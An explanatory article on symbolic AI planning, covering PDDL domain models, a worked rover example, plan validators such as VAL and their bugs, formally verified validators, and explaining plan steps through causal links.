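# Checking, explaining and reading symbolic plans before they are carried out

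## Symbolic plans and the domain models behind them

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out in advance which actions will achieve a goal. A symbolic planner does this using a written description of each available action, which gives the action's name, the conditions under which an agent can take it, and what it changes. In the simplest case, the resulting plan is an ordered list of named actions. Early applications included robot control, job-shop scheduling and the sequencing of spacecraft activities.

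Both the plan and the domain model behind it are explicit, so a second program can check the plan, a user can ask about it, and a person can read it before any robot moves. How useful this is depends on what one checks and how well the domain model fits the world.

### States, actions and plans

A state describes the world at one moment as a set of facts, such as "the rover is at the lander", and perhaps some numbers, such as a battery level. An action has preconditions, which must hold in the current state before the agent can take it, and effects, which turn the current state into the next one. It may also have a cost. The domain model is the written description of which actions exist, when an agent can take each one and what each one changes. A planning task consists of a domain model, a starting state and a goal.

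An action's effects list only what changes. This convention goes back to *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), which describes a problem solver of the same name for robots at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). An earlier system by Cordell Green needed special axioms for everything an action left unchanged, for instance that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes named only the relations that an action affects and assumed that the rest stay the same. Each action has a list of statements to delete and a list of statements to add, and applying both lists to the current state gives the next one.

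Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, give a compact formal definition. For a set of actions A and a set of states S, the transition function δ : A × S → S × ℝ maps an action and a state to the next state and the cost of reaching it. A plan π = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ solves the task if δ(π, I) = ⟨G, Σcᵢ⟩, where I is the starting state, G is the goal and cᵢ is the cost of action aᵢ. This notation leaves the preconditions implicit. A plan is valid if the domain model allows each action in the state where it is applied and the last state meets the goal. It is optimal if no valid plan costs less.

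Most researchers write planning tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and a committee drew up for a planning competition in 1998. A PDDL task consists of a domain description, which gives the general actions, and a problem description, which gives the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. One domain description can serve many problems. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) extended the language for the 2002 competition with durations and a standard treatment of numbers, so that an action can require and use up a quantity such as battery charge. Many planners handle only part of the language.

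### A rover with ten units of charge

An example is a rover that works among three places: a lander L, a ridge R and a crater C. Driving in either direction uses 2 units of charge between L and R, 2 between R and C, and 3 between L and C. The domain model has three kinds of action.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Drive from x to y | Rover at x; open track from x to y; charge at least the cost of the track | Rover at y and no longer at x; charge falls by the cost of the track |
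| Photograph x | Rover at x; charge at least 1 | Photo of x in memory; charge falls by 1 |
| Sample the ridge | Rover at R; charge at least 2 | Ridge sample on board; charge falls by 2 |

In PDDL2.1 the drive action looks roughly like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?x ?y - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?x) (track ?x ?y)
                     (>= (charge) (track-cost ?x ?y)))
  :effect (and (not (at ?x)) (at ?y)
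               (decrease (charge) (track-cost ?x ?y))))
```

The rover starts at L with 10 units. Its goal is to have a ridge sample and a crater photo and to be back at L. This plan does it:

| Step | Action | Cost | Charge left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive from L to R | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | Sample the ridge | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | Drive from R to C | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | Photograph C | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | Drive from C to L | 3 | 0 |

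The plan uses 10 units, and no plan uses fewer. The sample and the photo use 3 units in total whatever the route, and the shortest round trip from L through both R and C uses 7. Making the same loop in the other direction, crater first, also uses 10, so a planner might return either order.

Suppose a rockfall closes the track between L and C. In PDDL, closing the track means deleting only two lines, one for each direction, because the language has no shorthand for a two-way relation. (PDDL authors usually list such facts with the starting state, but since these facts determine which drives exist, it is convenient to count them as part of the domain model.) The rover must then return from the crater by way of the ridge, so the round trip takes 8 units instead of 7, and the two goals together need 11. A rover that attempted both would get back to the ridge with 1 unit left, but the next drive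 needs 2. Each goal alone is still achievable, since the sample and return need 6 units and the photo and return need 9.

### Four questions about the same plan

Calling the five-step plan "right" could mean that it is valid in the model, that it is optimal, that a person understands it, or that it will work when carried out. People easily switch between these meanings, and a program can check only some of them.

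Validity is the easy property to check, and the check is the same however the planner found the plan. A program such as VAL, a widely used plan validator, steps through the actions, checks each precondition, updates the state and compares the final state with the goal. For the rover, this takes five rounds of arithmetic, which a person could do on paper.

A program can in principle also use the model to check whether a plan is optimal, but this takes much more work than checking whether it is valid. The program must rule out every better plan, and on a large task it may run out of time or memory first. A valid plan can be wasteful if the rover has units to spare. With 12 units on board, for example, it could go out and back by way of the ridge, using 11. Which plan is optimal also depends on the metric. Fox and Long point out that the same starting state and goal can have entirely different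 optimal plans under different metrics, and a planner's metric need not be the user's. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) reports that a number of planners at the time could minimise a plan's total duration in complex domains with time and numbers, but almost none could optimise anything else, such as total cost.

Whether a plan is understood depends on its reader. Fox and colleagues give an example from electricity supply, in which a planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The network would have no flexibility left by the evening peak, so the planner had to reconfigure the flows while the load was light. An operator could verify every precondition of that step and still not see why it was there. Baier, Keane and colleagues note in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that a plan of hundreds or thousands of steps is hard to convey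 even when it is only a sequence of actions. A program can shorten, draw or annotate a plan, but finding out whether anyone has understood it requires evidence from people.

A program that has only the domain model also cannot settle whether the plan will work in the world, because the model may be wrong. Nilsson and Fikes told their readers to distinguish applying an operator to a world model, which happens during planning, from executing the routine behind it, which makes the robot move. If loose sand raises the charge needed to drive from C to L to 4 units, the five-step plan is still valid in the model but leaves the rover stranded. A plan that is invalid in the model may also work in the world. The 11-unit trip in the closed-track variant would succeed if the battery held a little more than its specification. A program can help by watching the execution and comparing it with the model's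 predictions, but by then the rover is already on its way.

### Why people wanted plans they could read

The first symbolic planners were for robots, but planners for instructing people soon followed. *Plan for a Computer-Based Consultant System* (Nilsson, Agin and colleagues, 1974) set out a five-year SRI project to build an expert consultant for a human apprentice who checks and repairs electro-mechanical equipment, so a person had to be able to follow its plans. A year later, *A Structure for Plans and Behavior* (Sacerdoti, 1975) presented NOAH (Nets of Action Hierarchies), a set of programs with a new way of representing actions. NOAH was meant to store expertise about the actions of a particular domain and impart it to a person working alongside the system.

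Builders of expert systems, which drew conclusions from specialists' codified knowledge, also had a commercial reason to value explanations. Baier and colleagues recall that these builders long considered the ability to explain and justify decisions essential to successful deployment. Planning researchers also used explanations for a purpose that had little to do with human readers. Systems that adapted old plans to new tasks often stored a plan with an account of why it was valid, which helped determine which parts to keep when the task changed.

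PDDL made domain models easier to read, more or less as a by-product. McDermott's maxim for the language, "physics, not advice", meant that a domain model should describe what actions do and give the planner no hints about how to search. Fox and Long adopted the maxim but conceded that every model simplifies and that none is purely physics. Still, an engineer who knows rovers but not search algorithms can read the drive action above and object to it. Fox, Long and Magazzeni later gave this readability as one of their main reasons for thinking that plans are well suited to explanation.

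Progress towards systems that work well with people has not been steady. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2022), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, observe that such systems were never high on AI's technical agenda, and that the field's best-known successes came far from people, as with the Mars rovers, or in contests against them, as in chess and Go. They attribute part of the reluctance to a worry about cheating, since a person in the loop might be doing the intelligent work.

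### Explainable planning as a research field

In 2016 DARPA, the US defence research agency, launched a programme on explainable AI that was mainly concerned with machine learning. Fox, Long and Magazzeni responded in 2017 with an agenda for explainable planning. They took three motives from the wider debate: people need grounds to trust a system, they need to interact with it when it proposes something they would not have done, and they need to find out why a decision was wrong or different from their own. They argued that planning was well placed to meet these needs because planners work from explicit models and most of them choose by deterministic, repeatable rules.

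The second half of that argument is weaker than the first. Fox and colleagues say the rules are transparent to the programmer, but an operator rarely wants a programmer's account. Many planners choose actions by estimating the remaining distance to the goal, and Fox and colleagues give "because it got me closer to the goal" as an example of an answer that explains nothing. Magazzeni (2019) made the point on a slide for a later talk that white-box AI also needs explaining.

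The agenda consists mostly of questions a planning system should be able to answer. Why did you do that? Why didn't you do something else, which I would have done? Why is your proposal cheaper, safer or more efficient than mine? Why can't you do that? The last two questions arise while a plan is running. Why do I need to replan now? Why don't I need to replan now? Fox and colleagues illustrate the need to replan with an underwater vehicle on an inspection mission. At time 215 it observed that two waypoints were not connected. The plan relied on that connection at time 401, and monitoring software identified both the changed fact and the later action it would block. Fox and colleagues also distinguished explaining why a planner made its decisions, which was their subject, from the older task of helping people understand a finished plan, though later writers have mostly dropped this distinction.

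In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati defined the topic more narrowly. They covered explanations of a plan as the solution to a given planning task and left out execution, which excluded the two questions about replanning. For them, an explanation begins when someone asks "why this plan?" or "why not that one?" and succeeds when it helps the person verify that the alternative fails or is no better than the proposed plan. This demanding test ties explanation closely to checking, because the person should be able to confirm something about the plan and not merely feel satisfied. They attribute the need for explanation to two gaps. The reader may be unable to follow the reasoning, or may have a different model of the task, in which case the remedy is to correct the reader's model, which is called model reconciliation. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive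 Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, likewise start from a mismatch between the proposed plan and what the user expected.

The survey also distinguishes three kinds of reader. An end user works with the plan or is affected by it, a domain designer writes the model, and an algorithm designer builds the planner. Only the algorithm designer has much use for a trace of the search. For the other two, the survey favours explanations in terms of the model, because anyone who has the model can evaluate a plan's properties without knowing how the planner arrived at it.

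Explainable planning is the study of how to answer people's questions about plans and planners' decisions, mostly by using the domain model. The field's first workshop at ICAPS, the main international conference on automated planning, took place in 2018, according to *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019). The workshop has since changed its name from Explainable AI Planning to Human-Aware and Explainable Planning, and it now also covers scheduling and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from experience how to act. Baier and colleagues propose going further and merging the study of explanation in planning, reinforcement learning and robotics, because they think each field's methods apply in principle to the others.

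The programmes of the two latest meetings, ICAPS's *HAXP* (2025) in Melbourne and ICAPS's *HAXP* (2026) in Dublin, give an idea of current interests. The seven papers accepted for Melbourne included a user study of how people explain differences in quality between plans, and a method for repairing faulty PDDL domain models with large language models. For Dublin, the organisers added large language models to the list of topics. The nine papers included one by Hopkins, Vasileiou and Sreedharan on whether such models explain plans well, and one by Sheng, Bercher and Sreedharan on how hard it is to lie in model reconciliation.

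## Plan validity and the programs that check it

For the simplest kind of plan, the method that a validator such as VAL uses can be described in half a page. Checking is harder when actions take time, quantities change continuously or the plan has to follow a hierarchy of tasks. Validators have also turned out to contain bugs.

### Running the check on the rover

A validator first parses the domain description, the problem description and the plan. It also looks for malformed input, such as a plan that names an action the domain model lacks or gives an action an object of the wrong type. It then grounds each action in the plan by replacing the variables with particular objects. For example, "drive from x to y" becomes "drive from C to L", with preconditions about C and L.

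The main part is a loop that takes each action in turn, tests its preconditions and updates the state, then tests the goal at the end. If any precondition fails, the plan is invalid. For facts, the new state is s′ = (s \ Del) ∪ Add, where s is the old state and Del and Add are the action's delete and add lists. Any fact that a state does not list counts as false. Numbers such as the charge change by ordinary arithmetic.

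Suppose the rover sets out with 9 units of charge instead of 10 and follows the same five steps.

| Step | Action | Charge before | Charge needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive from L to R | 9 | 2 | 7 left |
| 2 | Sample the ridge | 7 | 2 | 5 left |
| 3 | Drive from R to C | 5 | 2 | 3 left |
| 4 | Photograph C | 3 | 1 | 2 left |
| 5 | Drive from C to L | 2 | 3 | Precondition fails |

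The plan is invalid because the charge is too low for the last drive, even though the rover already has both the sample and the photo. The drive's other two preconditions hold, since the rover is at C and the track to L is open. No plan works with 9 units, because reaching the goal takes at least 10, but rejecting this one plan does not prove that. Proving it requires a certificate that no plan exists.

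### Why checking costs less than planning

A validator makes one pass through the plan, while a planner has to choose among sequences. The rover model has 13 ground actions, counting every way of filling in the places. These are nine drives (including three from a place to itself, which no track permits), three photographs and one sample. That gives 13⁵, or 371,293, sequences of five actions. With 10 units of charge, only two of them are valid, the loop in each direction. Checking any five-action sequence takes at most five rounds. There are about 5 × 10⁵⁵ sequences of 50 actions, but checking one takes at most 50 rounds. A good planner skips most of these sequences, but no known planner avoids exponential growth on every task.

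Checking an ordinary plan takes polynomial time, as Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) note in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*. This means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The input includes the plan, however, and a small task may need a very long plan. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs has a short description, but its shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and a validator must step through all of them.

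A validator needs to ground only the actions that occur in the plan, which is five of the rover's 13. Many planners ground every action at the outset, which can be a bottleneck on large tasks. Lauer, Lin and Bercher (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence*, give this bottleneck as the reason VAL works directly from the ungrounded model.

### VAL and the 2002 competition

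Drew McDermott had written a simple validator for the original PDDL, but it accepted only plans whose actions follow one another in sequence. This was not enough for the 2002 competition, whose organisers had about 5,000 PDDL2.1 plans to judge, so they built VAL to check the plans automatically. VAL was available to anyone through ICAPS's *Resources* page for the competition, with a warning that it could not yet handle continuous effects.

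Competitors used VAL to debug their planners and to find out what the new language meant. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, observe that few people read a formal semantics in full, and that it is easier to test one's understanding by trying examples on a validator. They also think a shared validator is useful even when a planner comes with a proof that it returns only valid plans, because the proof assumes that the planner's developers read the language correctly.

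### Actions that take time

In a PDDL2.1 plan, each action can have a start time and a duration, so actions can overlap. The domain model can set conditions for an action's start, for its end and for the whole time in between (invariants). For example, if driving takes 20 minutes and requires an open radio link throughout, a validator has to detect whether another action closes the link 12 minutes into the drive.

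Fox and Long reduce this to the simpler kind of check. They replace each action with two instantaneous events, its start and its end, and merge the events of all actions into one timeline. Between each pair of neighbouring events, they insert a test of every invariant that applies. One test per gap is enough as long as facts and quantities change only at events. They also require every action that starts to finish within the plan, even though people often want only an action's initial effect, such as the flame from striking a match. The end of an action may undo something the goal needs, so a plan that stopped before then could wrongly appear to succeed.

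Two events at the same instant raise another problem, because the result might depend on which really came first. Fox and Long allow actions a and b to coincide only if they do not interfere:

Pre(a) ∩ (Add(b) ∪ Del(b)) = ∅, Pre(b) ∩ (Add(a) ∪ Del(a)) = ∅, and Add(a) ∩ Del(b) = Add(b) ∩ Del(a) = ∅.

Here Pre(a) is the set of facts that a's preconditions mention. Similar conditions apply to numbers. Neither action may change a quantity that the other reads, and both may change the same quantity only by adding to it or subtracting from it. Fox and Long call this the rule of "no moving targets", and it applies even when the change would do no harm. For example, a rover at the ridge with 8 units of charge cannot take its sample and a photograph at the same instant, although together they need only 3, because each action tests the charge that the other reduces. The strict rule keeps the checking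 time polynomial, whereas under a more permissive rule the checker would have to consider the different orders in which the actions' tests and effects might occur.

The rover could take the photograph slightly later, but the validator needs a rule for how much later is enough. Computers and plans represent most numbers with limited precision, so an action required at exactly time √2 might be listed at 1.41. VAL therefore tests numerical conditions to within a tolerance, which is also the smallest gap it allows between interfering events. The default is 0.01, according to King's College London's page for the program. A plan in which the rover samples the ridge at time 10 and photographs it at 10.005 fails with this setting, but could pass with a smaller one.

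Fox and Long defend the use of a tolerance by arguing that a plan should not rely on finer timing than the system carrying it out can deliver. That is reasonable, but the tolerance should then reflect how precisely the robot can time its actions, and in 2002 the people running the validator set it and told planner developers only informally. Fox and Long suggested that the author of the domain model might be a better person to choose it.

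### Quantities that change continuously

In the rover model, each drive takes its charge from the battery all at once. A real battery drains while the wheels turn, and solar panels may be recharging it at the same time. PDDL2.1 can describe this by giving each action a rate of change, and the rates of simultaneous actions add up. A validator then has to solve differential equations to find the charge at a given moment.

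Invariants are then harder to check, because one test per gap is no longer enough. Howey and colleagues give the example t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for t between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1. A validator that tested only the two ends could accept a plan in which a battery ran flat partway through. VAL instead searches for the roots of the expression, the points where it equals zero.

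Finding every root is difficult for arbitrary functions, so VAL restricts what it accepts. In *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, Howey and Long (2003) guaranteed a verdict only if all continuous changes were linear, or if they were polynomial and no invariant involved a polynomial of degree above two. By 2004, VAL covered polynomials more generally and some exponential functions. Howey and colleagues also proved that all quantities are polynomial functions of time if no quantity's rate of change depends on that quantity, directly or through others, and no rate involves dividing by a changing quantity.

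For invariants that are still too complex, VAL has an option to assume that they hold and continue. A plan that passes in this mode is valid only if someone confirms those conditions separately. King's College London's page says this may be trivial for a human, but a user who sees only the final verdict could easily miss the need for it.

### Repair advice and early use in space operations

In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. It can also produce a full document with a step-by-step account, a chart of when each action runs, graphs of the changing quantities and advice on repair. VAL derives the advice from the failed precondition by leaving out the parts that already hold. For the rover with 9 units, it would omit the position and the track and report that the charge is 2 and must be at least 3. If a precondition has the form "A or B", VAL lists both alternatives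 and reports that at least one must hold.

The basic advice identifies the missing condition but not an action that would achieve it. Howey and colleagues automated simple repairs, such as those where only one action could achieve the condition, and left other choices to the user. In the worst case, repairing a plan is as hard as planning from scratch. The model has no action that raises the rover's charge, so the rover's operator would have to supply a fuller battery or give up one of the goals.

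They designed this advice for people who write plans by hand. One of their projects concerned operations for Beagle 2, a British Mars lander whose power model was too complicated for the planning programs of the time. Some mission goals were also political, ambiguous or changeable, and hard to express in any planning language. In their scheme, a person drafts a plan, VAL simulates it and reports the flaws, and the person revises it, repeating the process as needed. In their example, the lander's activities draw more power than the solar panels supply, and VAL finds the intervals when the battery charge falls below the permitted minimum. They hoped that operators who resisted being replaced by an autonomous system would come to trust one that started by checking the operators' own plans.

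### Plans that must follow a hierarchy

Some domain models restrict how a plan is derived as well as what it achieves. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the model includes methods for breaking abstract tasks into smaller ones until only ordinary actions remain. A plan is valid only if its actions can be carried out and result from breaking down the initial task. For instance, a mission might require every photograph to come from an "inspect" task. One method breaks this task into a calibration and one photograph, and another breaks it into a calibration and two photographs. If inspections can overlap, a validator given a list of calibrations and photographs has to work out which belong together.

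Behnke and colleagues proved that checking such plans is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. The problem remains NP-complete when the validator receives the actions in an order that can be carried out, and even when the actions have no preconditions or effects.

Their proof uses vertex cover, the known NP-complete problem of deciding whether one can choose k points in a network so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. Behnke and colleagues turn each point into an action and write a sequence containing several copies of each action. One group of abstract tasks uses up all the copies for the points that are not chosen. Each line also has a task, which must use a copy of the action for one of the line's two ends, and filler tasks use the remaining copies. The methods can produce the whole sequence exactly when a suitable choice of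 points exists, so a fast validator would also solve vertex cover quickly.

The difficulty comes from tasks that interleave. On grounded models, if every method puts its subtasks in a fixed order, checking a sequence resembles parsing a sentence with a grammar and takes polynomial time. Lauer and colleagues showed that a fixed order does not make checking easier on ungrounded models. Checking is then PSPACE-complete if every method produces at least one task, and EXPTIME-complete if methods may produce none. PSPACE contains all of NP, and an EXPTIME-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Of the 35 domains in the 2023 competition on hierarchical planning, 19 had no empty methods and so fell into the PSPACE-complete case.

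Existing validators for hierarchical plans use parsing algorithms, translate the validity question into propositional logic for a general-purpose solver, or translate it into a new planning problem and run a planner. A validator that runs a planner is hardly simpler than the system it checks. If only the final state matters, a user can ignore the hierarchy and run the ordinary check on the list of actions. This check is not enough when the methods encode rules, such as a procedure that operators must follow.

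### Bugs in the validators

The argument for a separate validator is that a planner can use any trick that speeds up its search, and nobody has to trust the planner as long as a small, simple program checks the result. If the two programs fail independently, an invalid plan gets through only when both fail on the same plan. This argument assumes that validators are simple, that they are independent of the planners and that everyone agrees on what the language means, but none of these assumptions holds completely for VAL.

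In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) compared how many lines of code some basic definitions take in VAL, in Patrik Haslum's validator INVAL, and in their own version, written in the logic of Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. They tried to count only the code for simple plans, but call the comparison indicative because the three support different features.

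| Definition | VAL | INVAL | Isabelle/HOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying an action | 75 | 23 | 3 |
| Whether a state permits an action | 67 | 69 | 15 |
| Whether an action is well formed | 87 | 77 | 25 |
| Whether a plan is valid | 224 | 163 | 50 |

They also found bugs in VAL. The most serious made it accept invalid plans, which defeats the purpose of the check. VAL confused facts whose object names spell the same thing when run together. Suppose the rover's map has four places called A, AB, BC and C, and the only track runs from A to BC. VAL could allow a drive from AB to C, since both pairs of names spell ABC. It also sometimes rejected a valid plan containing an action with no preconditions, and it crashed on 111 of about 1,370 plans for competition problems.

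The confusion over names did not show up on any competition problem, so years of competitions had tested VAL heavily without exposing it. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported all the bugs to the programs' maintainers.

VAL's independence from planners is also doubtful, since planner developers have used it for debugging from the beginning. If VAL implements PDDL incorrectly, a developer who adjusts a planner until VAL accepts its plans will copy the mistake. Haslum's *INVAL*, the Independent PDDL Plan Validator, addresses this problem. According to its documentation, it is meant to complement VAL with a simple implementation of PDDL as the literature defines it. Agreement between the two programs justifies more confidence in a result, while disagreement points to a flaw in one of them or an ambiguity in PDDL.

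INVAL is limited as a second check on a plan because it is slow and does not handle temporal plans. It also had a bug that made it run forever on domain models with circular type definitions when its type checker was on.

Some disagreements between validators have no right answer. PDDL lets a modeller declare that a type belongs under "either" of two others, and validators interpret this differently. Abdulaziz and Lammich left the feature out of their new validator because its meaning was unclear. In one competition problem, VAL and INVAL accepted a declaration that gave a type but listed no objects, while the new validator rejected it, following a published grammar for the language. These cases show that the definition of valid PDDL was still not fully settled 20 years after the language appeared, though neither has much to do with whether a robot could carry out the plan.

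### Validators with a proof of correctness

Abdulaziz and Lammich's own validator comes with a proof. They first wrote down in Isabelle/HOL what a valid plan is, using ordinary mathematical notions such as sets, without regard to efficiency. They then wrote an efficient algorithm and proved that it always gives the verdict the definition requires. Isabelle generated a program from the algorithm in the language Standard ML. The main theorem has this form:

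check_plan(P, π) succeeds ⟺ P is well formed and π is a valid plan for P.

Because the equivalence holds in both directions, it rules out wrongful rejections as well as wrongful acceptances. It also covers every plan and problem in the supported part of PDDL, including ones a tester is unlikely to think of, such as a problem with places called AB and C.

People must still trust several things. Readers have to judge for themselves whether the definition of a valid plan is right, though it is short enough to read. As sanity checks, Abdulaziz and Lammich also proved some theorems, for example that carrying out a well-typed plan never leads to a malformed state, and that the definition agrees with an earlier mathematical account of STRIPS by Vladimir Lifschitz. The proof itself relies on Isabelle's kernel, a small core that checks every step so that errors elsewhere in Isabelle cannot produce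 a false theorem. The parser and the command-line interface are not verified. If the parser misread the domain description, the verified part would correctly check the wrong problem. As with any program, people must also trust the compiler and the hardware.

The verified checker was fast enough to be practical. In the competition domain about planetary rovers, its longest check took 0.116 seconds, compared with 0.088 for VAL and 0.856 for INVAL. In the visitall domain, the longest checks took 1.3, 0.5 and 51 seconds respectively. Verified software is often much slower than unverified software. Abdulaziz and Lammich mention a verified program for checking other software that runs about 400 times slower than its unverified counterpart.

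Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, extended the method to actions with durations. They wrote a simpler definition than Fox and Long's and proved it equivalent to one that follows Fox and Long closely. Their definition accepts any gap in time above zero between interfering events, rather than requiring a fixed tolerance, and their validator calculates with exact fractions. They showed that a tolerance for time is avoidable in practice, though Fox and Long had thought otherwise. They also point out that VAL rejects otherwise valid plans if the user sets the tolerance too high.

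The more useful verdict depends on the purpose. A plan that relies on a gap of a millionth of a second is valid by the mathematical definition, but an operator whose rover keeps time to a tenth of a second would want it rejected.

The verified validator agreed with VAL on every plan tested, all of which two temporal planners had produced for domains from the 2014 competition. It was consistently slower than VAL but never took more than a second. The agreement is encouraging, but competition domains had also not revealed VAL's error in handling names.

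Both verified validators cover less of PDDL than VAL does. Numerical conditions are not among the listed features of either, so neither could check the rover plan as it stands. One could rewrite the model with eleven charge levels, from 0 to 10, and list which level follows from which. Fox and Long describe a vehicle's fuel this way, with the levels full, half and empty. This method works for small ranges of whole numbers but becomes unwieldy for larger ones, and it cannot express the continuously changing charge in the Beagle 2 model. A user who needs those features can currently use VAL, but it has not been proved correct.

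### Plans written by language models

Language models can also write plans in PDDL, but predicting the next word does not ensure that every precondition holds. A validator is useful because its result does not depend on where the plan came from. The cycle that Howey and colleagues designed for human planners could also work with a language model. The model writes a plan, the validator identifies the failed condition, and the model writes another. A plan that passes is as valid as one from a conventional planner, subject to the same doubts about the validator and the domain model, which a language model may also have written. The cycle does not guarantee a valid plan, and on a task with no solution, such as the rover's with 9 units, it would continue until someone stopped it.

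A language model could also check its own plan, but the check would be less useful because it would not be independent. If the model gets a precondition wrong while writing the plan, it may make the same mistake while checking it.

He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoReasoning*, used VAL to help train a language model at ByteDance. They accepted any plan that passed VAL, because a task may have many valid plans and comparing the model's answer with one stored solution would reject good ones. When the task asked for a plan of minimum or maximum cost, they also ran a conventional planner to find the optimal value and required the model's plan to match it.

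Two of their exercises had requirements that VAL does not check. In one, the model had to fill gaps in a partial plan while keeping the given actions in their exact positions. In the other, it had to put a plan's scrambled actions in order without adding or dropping any. Only one order works for the rover's five actions. The crater-first loop would pass VAL but fail this exercise, because it uses three different drives.

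He and colleagues filtered 34,123 planning problems down to 2,424, partly by having a model attempt each problem ten times and dropping those it always or never solved. They then trained a model with 150 billion parameters on these, together with 4,196 logic problems and their usual training data. Its score on an internal planning test rose from 46.7% to 53.0%. They do not state that they used VAL to judge this test, so neither figure shows how often the model wrote a valid plan. The improvement reflects both the logic problems and the planning problems.

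Ten attempts at each of 34,123 problems would produce about 340,000 plans to check, compared with 5,000 in the 2002 competition. No one could read that many. If the validator accepted invalid plans, they would enter the training data as correct examples.

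## Explaining an action by what it makes possible

A validator can confirm that the domain model allows the rover's drive to the ridge, but a reader may also want to know what the drive is for. One of the best-known ways to answer, listed by Chakraborti and colleagues, is to trace a chain from the action, through the later actions that depend on it, to the goal.

### Causal links in a finished plan

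A causal link connects a step that makes a fact true, the producer, with a later step or goal that needs the fact, the consumer. An exact definition for a plan a₁, …, aₙ uses two artificial steps. Step a₀ adds every fact in the starting state, and step aₙ₊₁ has the goal as its preconditions. A causal link runs from aᵢ to aⱼ for the fact p if:

i < j, p ∈ Add(aᵢ), p ∈ Pre(aⱼ), and p ∉ Del(aₖ) for every k with i < k < j.

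Some planners build their plans out of causal links and can hand them over with the result. Others search forward from the starting state and return only a list of actions, but a program can work out the links afterwards, as Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, point out. A simple way is to step through the plan as a validator does, while recording which step last made each fact true. When a step needs a fact, the program looks up the producer and stores the link. For the rover's five-step plan, this gives:

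| Producer | Fact | Consumer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Rover at L | Step 1 (drive to R) |
| Step 1 (drive to R) | Rover at R | Steps 2 and 3 |
| Step 2 (sample the ridge) | Ridge sample on board | Goal |
| Step 3 (drive to C) | Rover at C | Steps 4 and 5 |
| Step 4 (photograph C) | Photo of C in memory | Goal |
| Step 5 (drive to L) | Rover at L | Goal |

The table omits the open tracks, which all come from the starting state.

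Links can also expose wasted steps. If the rover had charge to spare and photographed the crater twice, the link to the goal would start from the second photograph and no link would start from the first, although a validator would accept both steps.

Charge does not fit this scheme well because every step lowers it, so no step makes it sufficient for a later one. The rover has the 3 units it needs for the last drive because it started with 10 and used only 7 in the first four steps. A chain of links therefore shows what a step makes possible but omits the charge it uses.

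### Why drive to the ridge?

Following the links forward from step 1 answers this question. The drive puts the rover at the ridge, sampling requires the rover to be there, and the sample is one of the goals. So the rover drives to the ridge to collect the sample.

Two other chains start from step 1. In both, being at the ridge lets the rover drive on to the crater. In the first, being at the crater lets it take the photo. In the second, being at the crater lets it drive to the lander, where it has to finish. The second chain implies that the rover leaves the lander in order to get to the lander, and nobody would offer that as an explanation, even though every link is correct.

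### Explanations as proofs

Seegebarth and colleagues, at Ulm University, turned this kind of reasoning into formal logic. They write CR(s, p, s′) for a causal link from step s to step s′ and Nec(s) for the claim that step s is necessary. Two of their rules cover the rover:

1. If CR(s, g, goal) holds for some goal fact g, then Nec(s).
2. If CR(s, p, s′) and Nec(s′) hold for some fact p and step s′, then Nec(s).

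An explanation is a proof of Nec(s) from these rules and the plan's links. In the case of the drive to the ridge, sampling is necessary by rule 1, so the drive is necessary by rule 2. If the planner is sound, so is the explanation, because it uses only the plan's structure and the rules.

The planner also breaks abstract tasks into smaller ones, so two further rules justify a step by the task it came from. For example, suppose a user wants to send someone a picture from a smartphone. Opening the album is necessary because it lets the user select a picture, which is needed for pressing "send by e-mail". Pressing "send by e-mail" is part of the task of sending the picture, and the proof ends there because the user asked for that task.

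The same system can explain why one step comes before another. The rover has to take its sample before it drives to the crater, even though no causal link connects the two steps. Sampling needs "rover at R", which the drive deletes, so driving between step 1 and the sampling would break the causal link between them. Seegebarth and colleagues record such threats and use them as reasons for the order.

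Proofs are easy to find, but there may be far too many of them. Seegebarth and colleagues tested a prototype on a plan with 26 ordinary steps and 21 abstract ones, giving it two seconds per step to find as many proofs as it could. It found between 1 and 8,147 for each step, with an average of 961. The number can grow exponentially with a step's distance from the goal, because each link may branch. They left the choice among these proofs to future work, but suggested that it might depend on length, the user's experience and which steps matter most to the mission. Depending on that choice, the user is told about the sample or about leaving the lander in order to return to it.

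### An assistant for setting up a home theatre

Bercher, Biundo and colleagues (2014), in *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain*, used these proofs in an assistant that helps people connect a satellite receiver, a Blu-ray player, an amplifier and a television. Most steps in its plans are instructions to plug a particular cable into a particular port. If a user asks why a step is needed, the assistant builds a proof and turns it into text, in the simplest case with one template for each logical rule. A typical answer traces the video signal from the player through an adapter and a cable to the amplifier, and then to the television.

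The assistant also uses causal links to decide whether an unexpected event affects the plan. It checks the links whose producer has already happened and whose consumer is still to come. If the facts on all those links still hold, the rest of the plan will work. Suppose a rockfall closes the track between the lander and the ridge while the rover is at the crater. No remaining step needs that track, so the plan still works. If the rocks instead close the track from the crater to the lander, the last drive loses a precondition and the rover needs a new plan.

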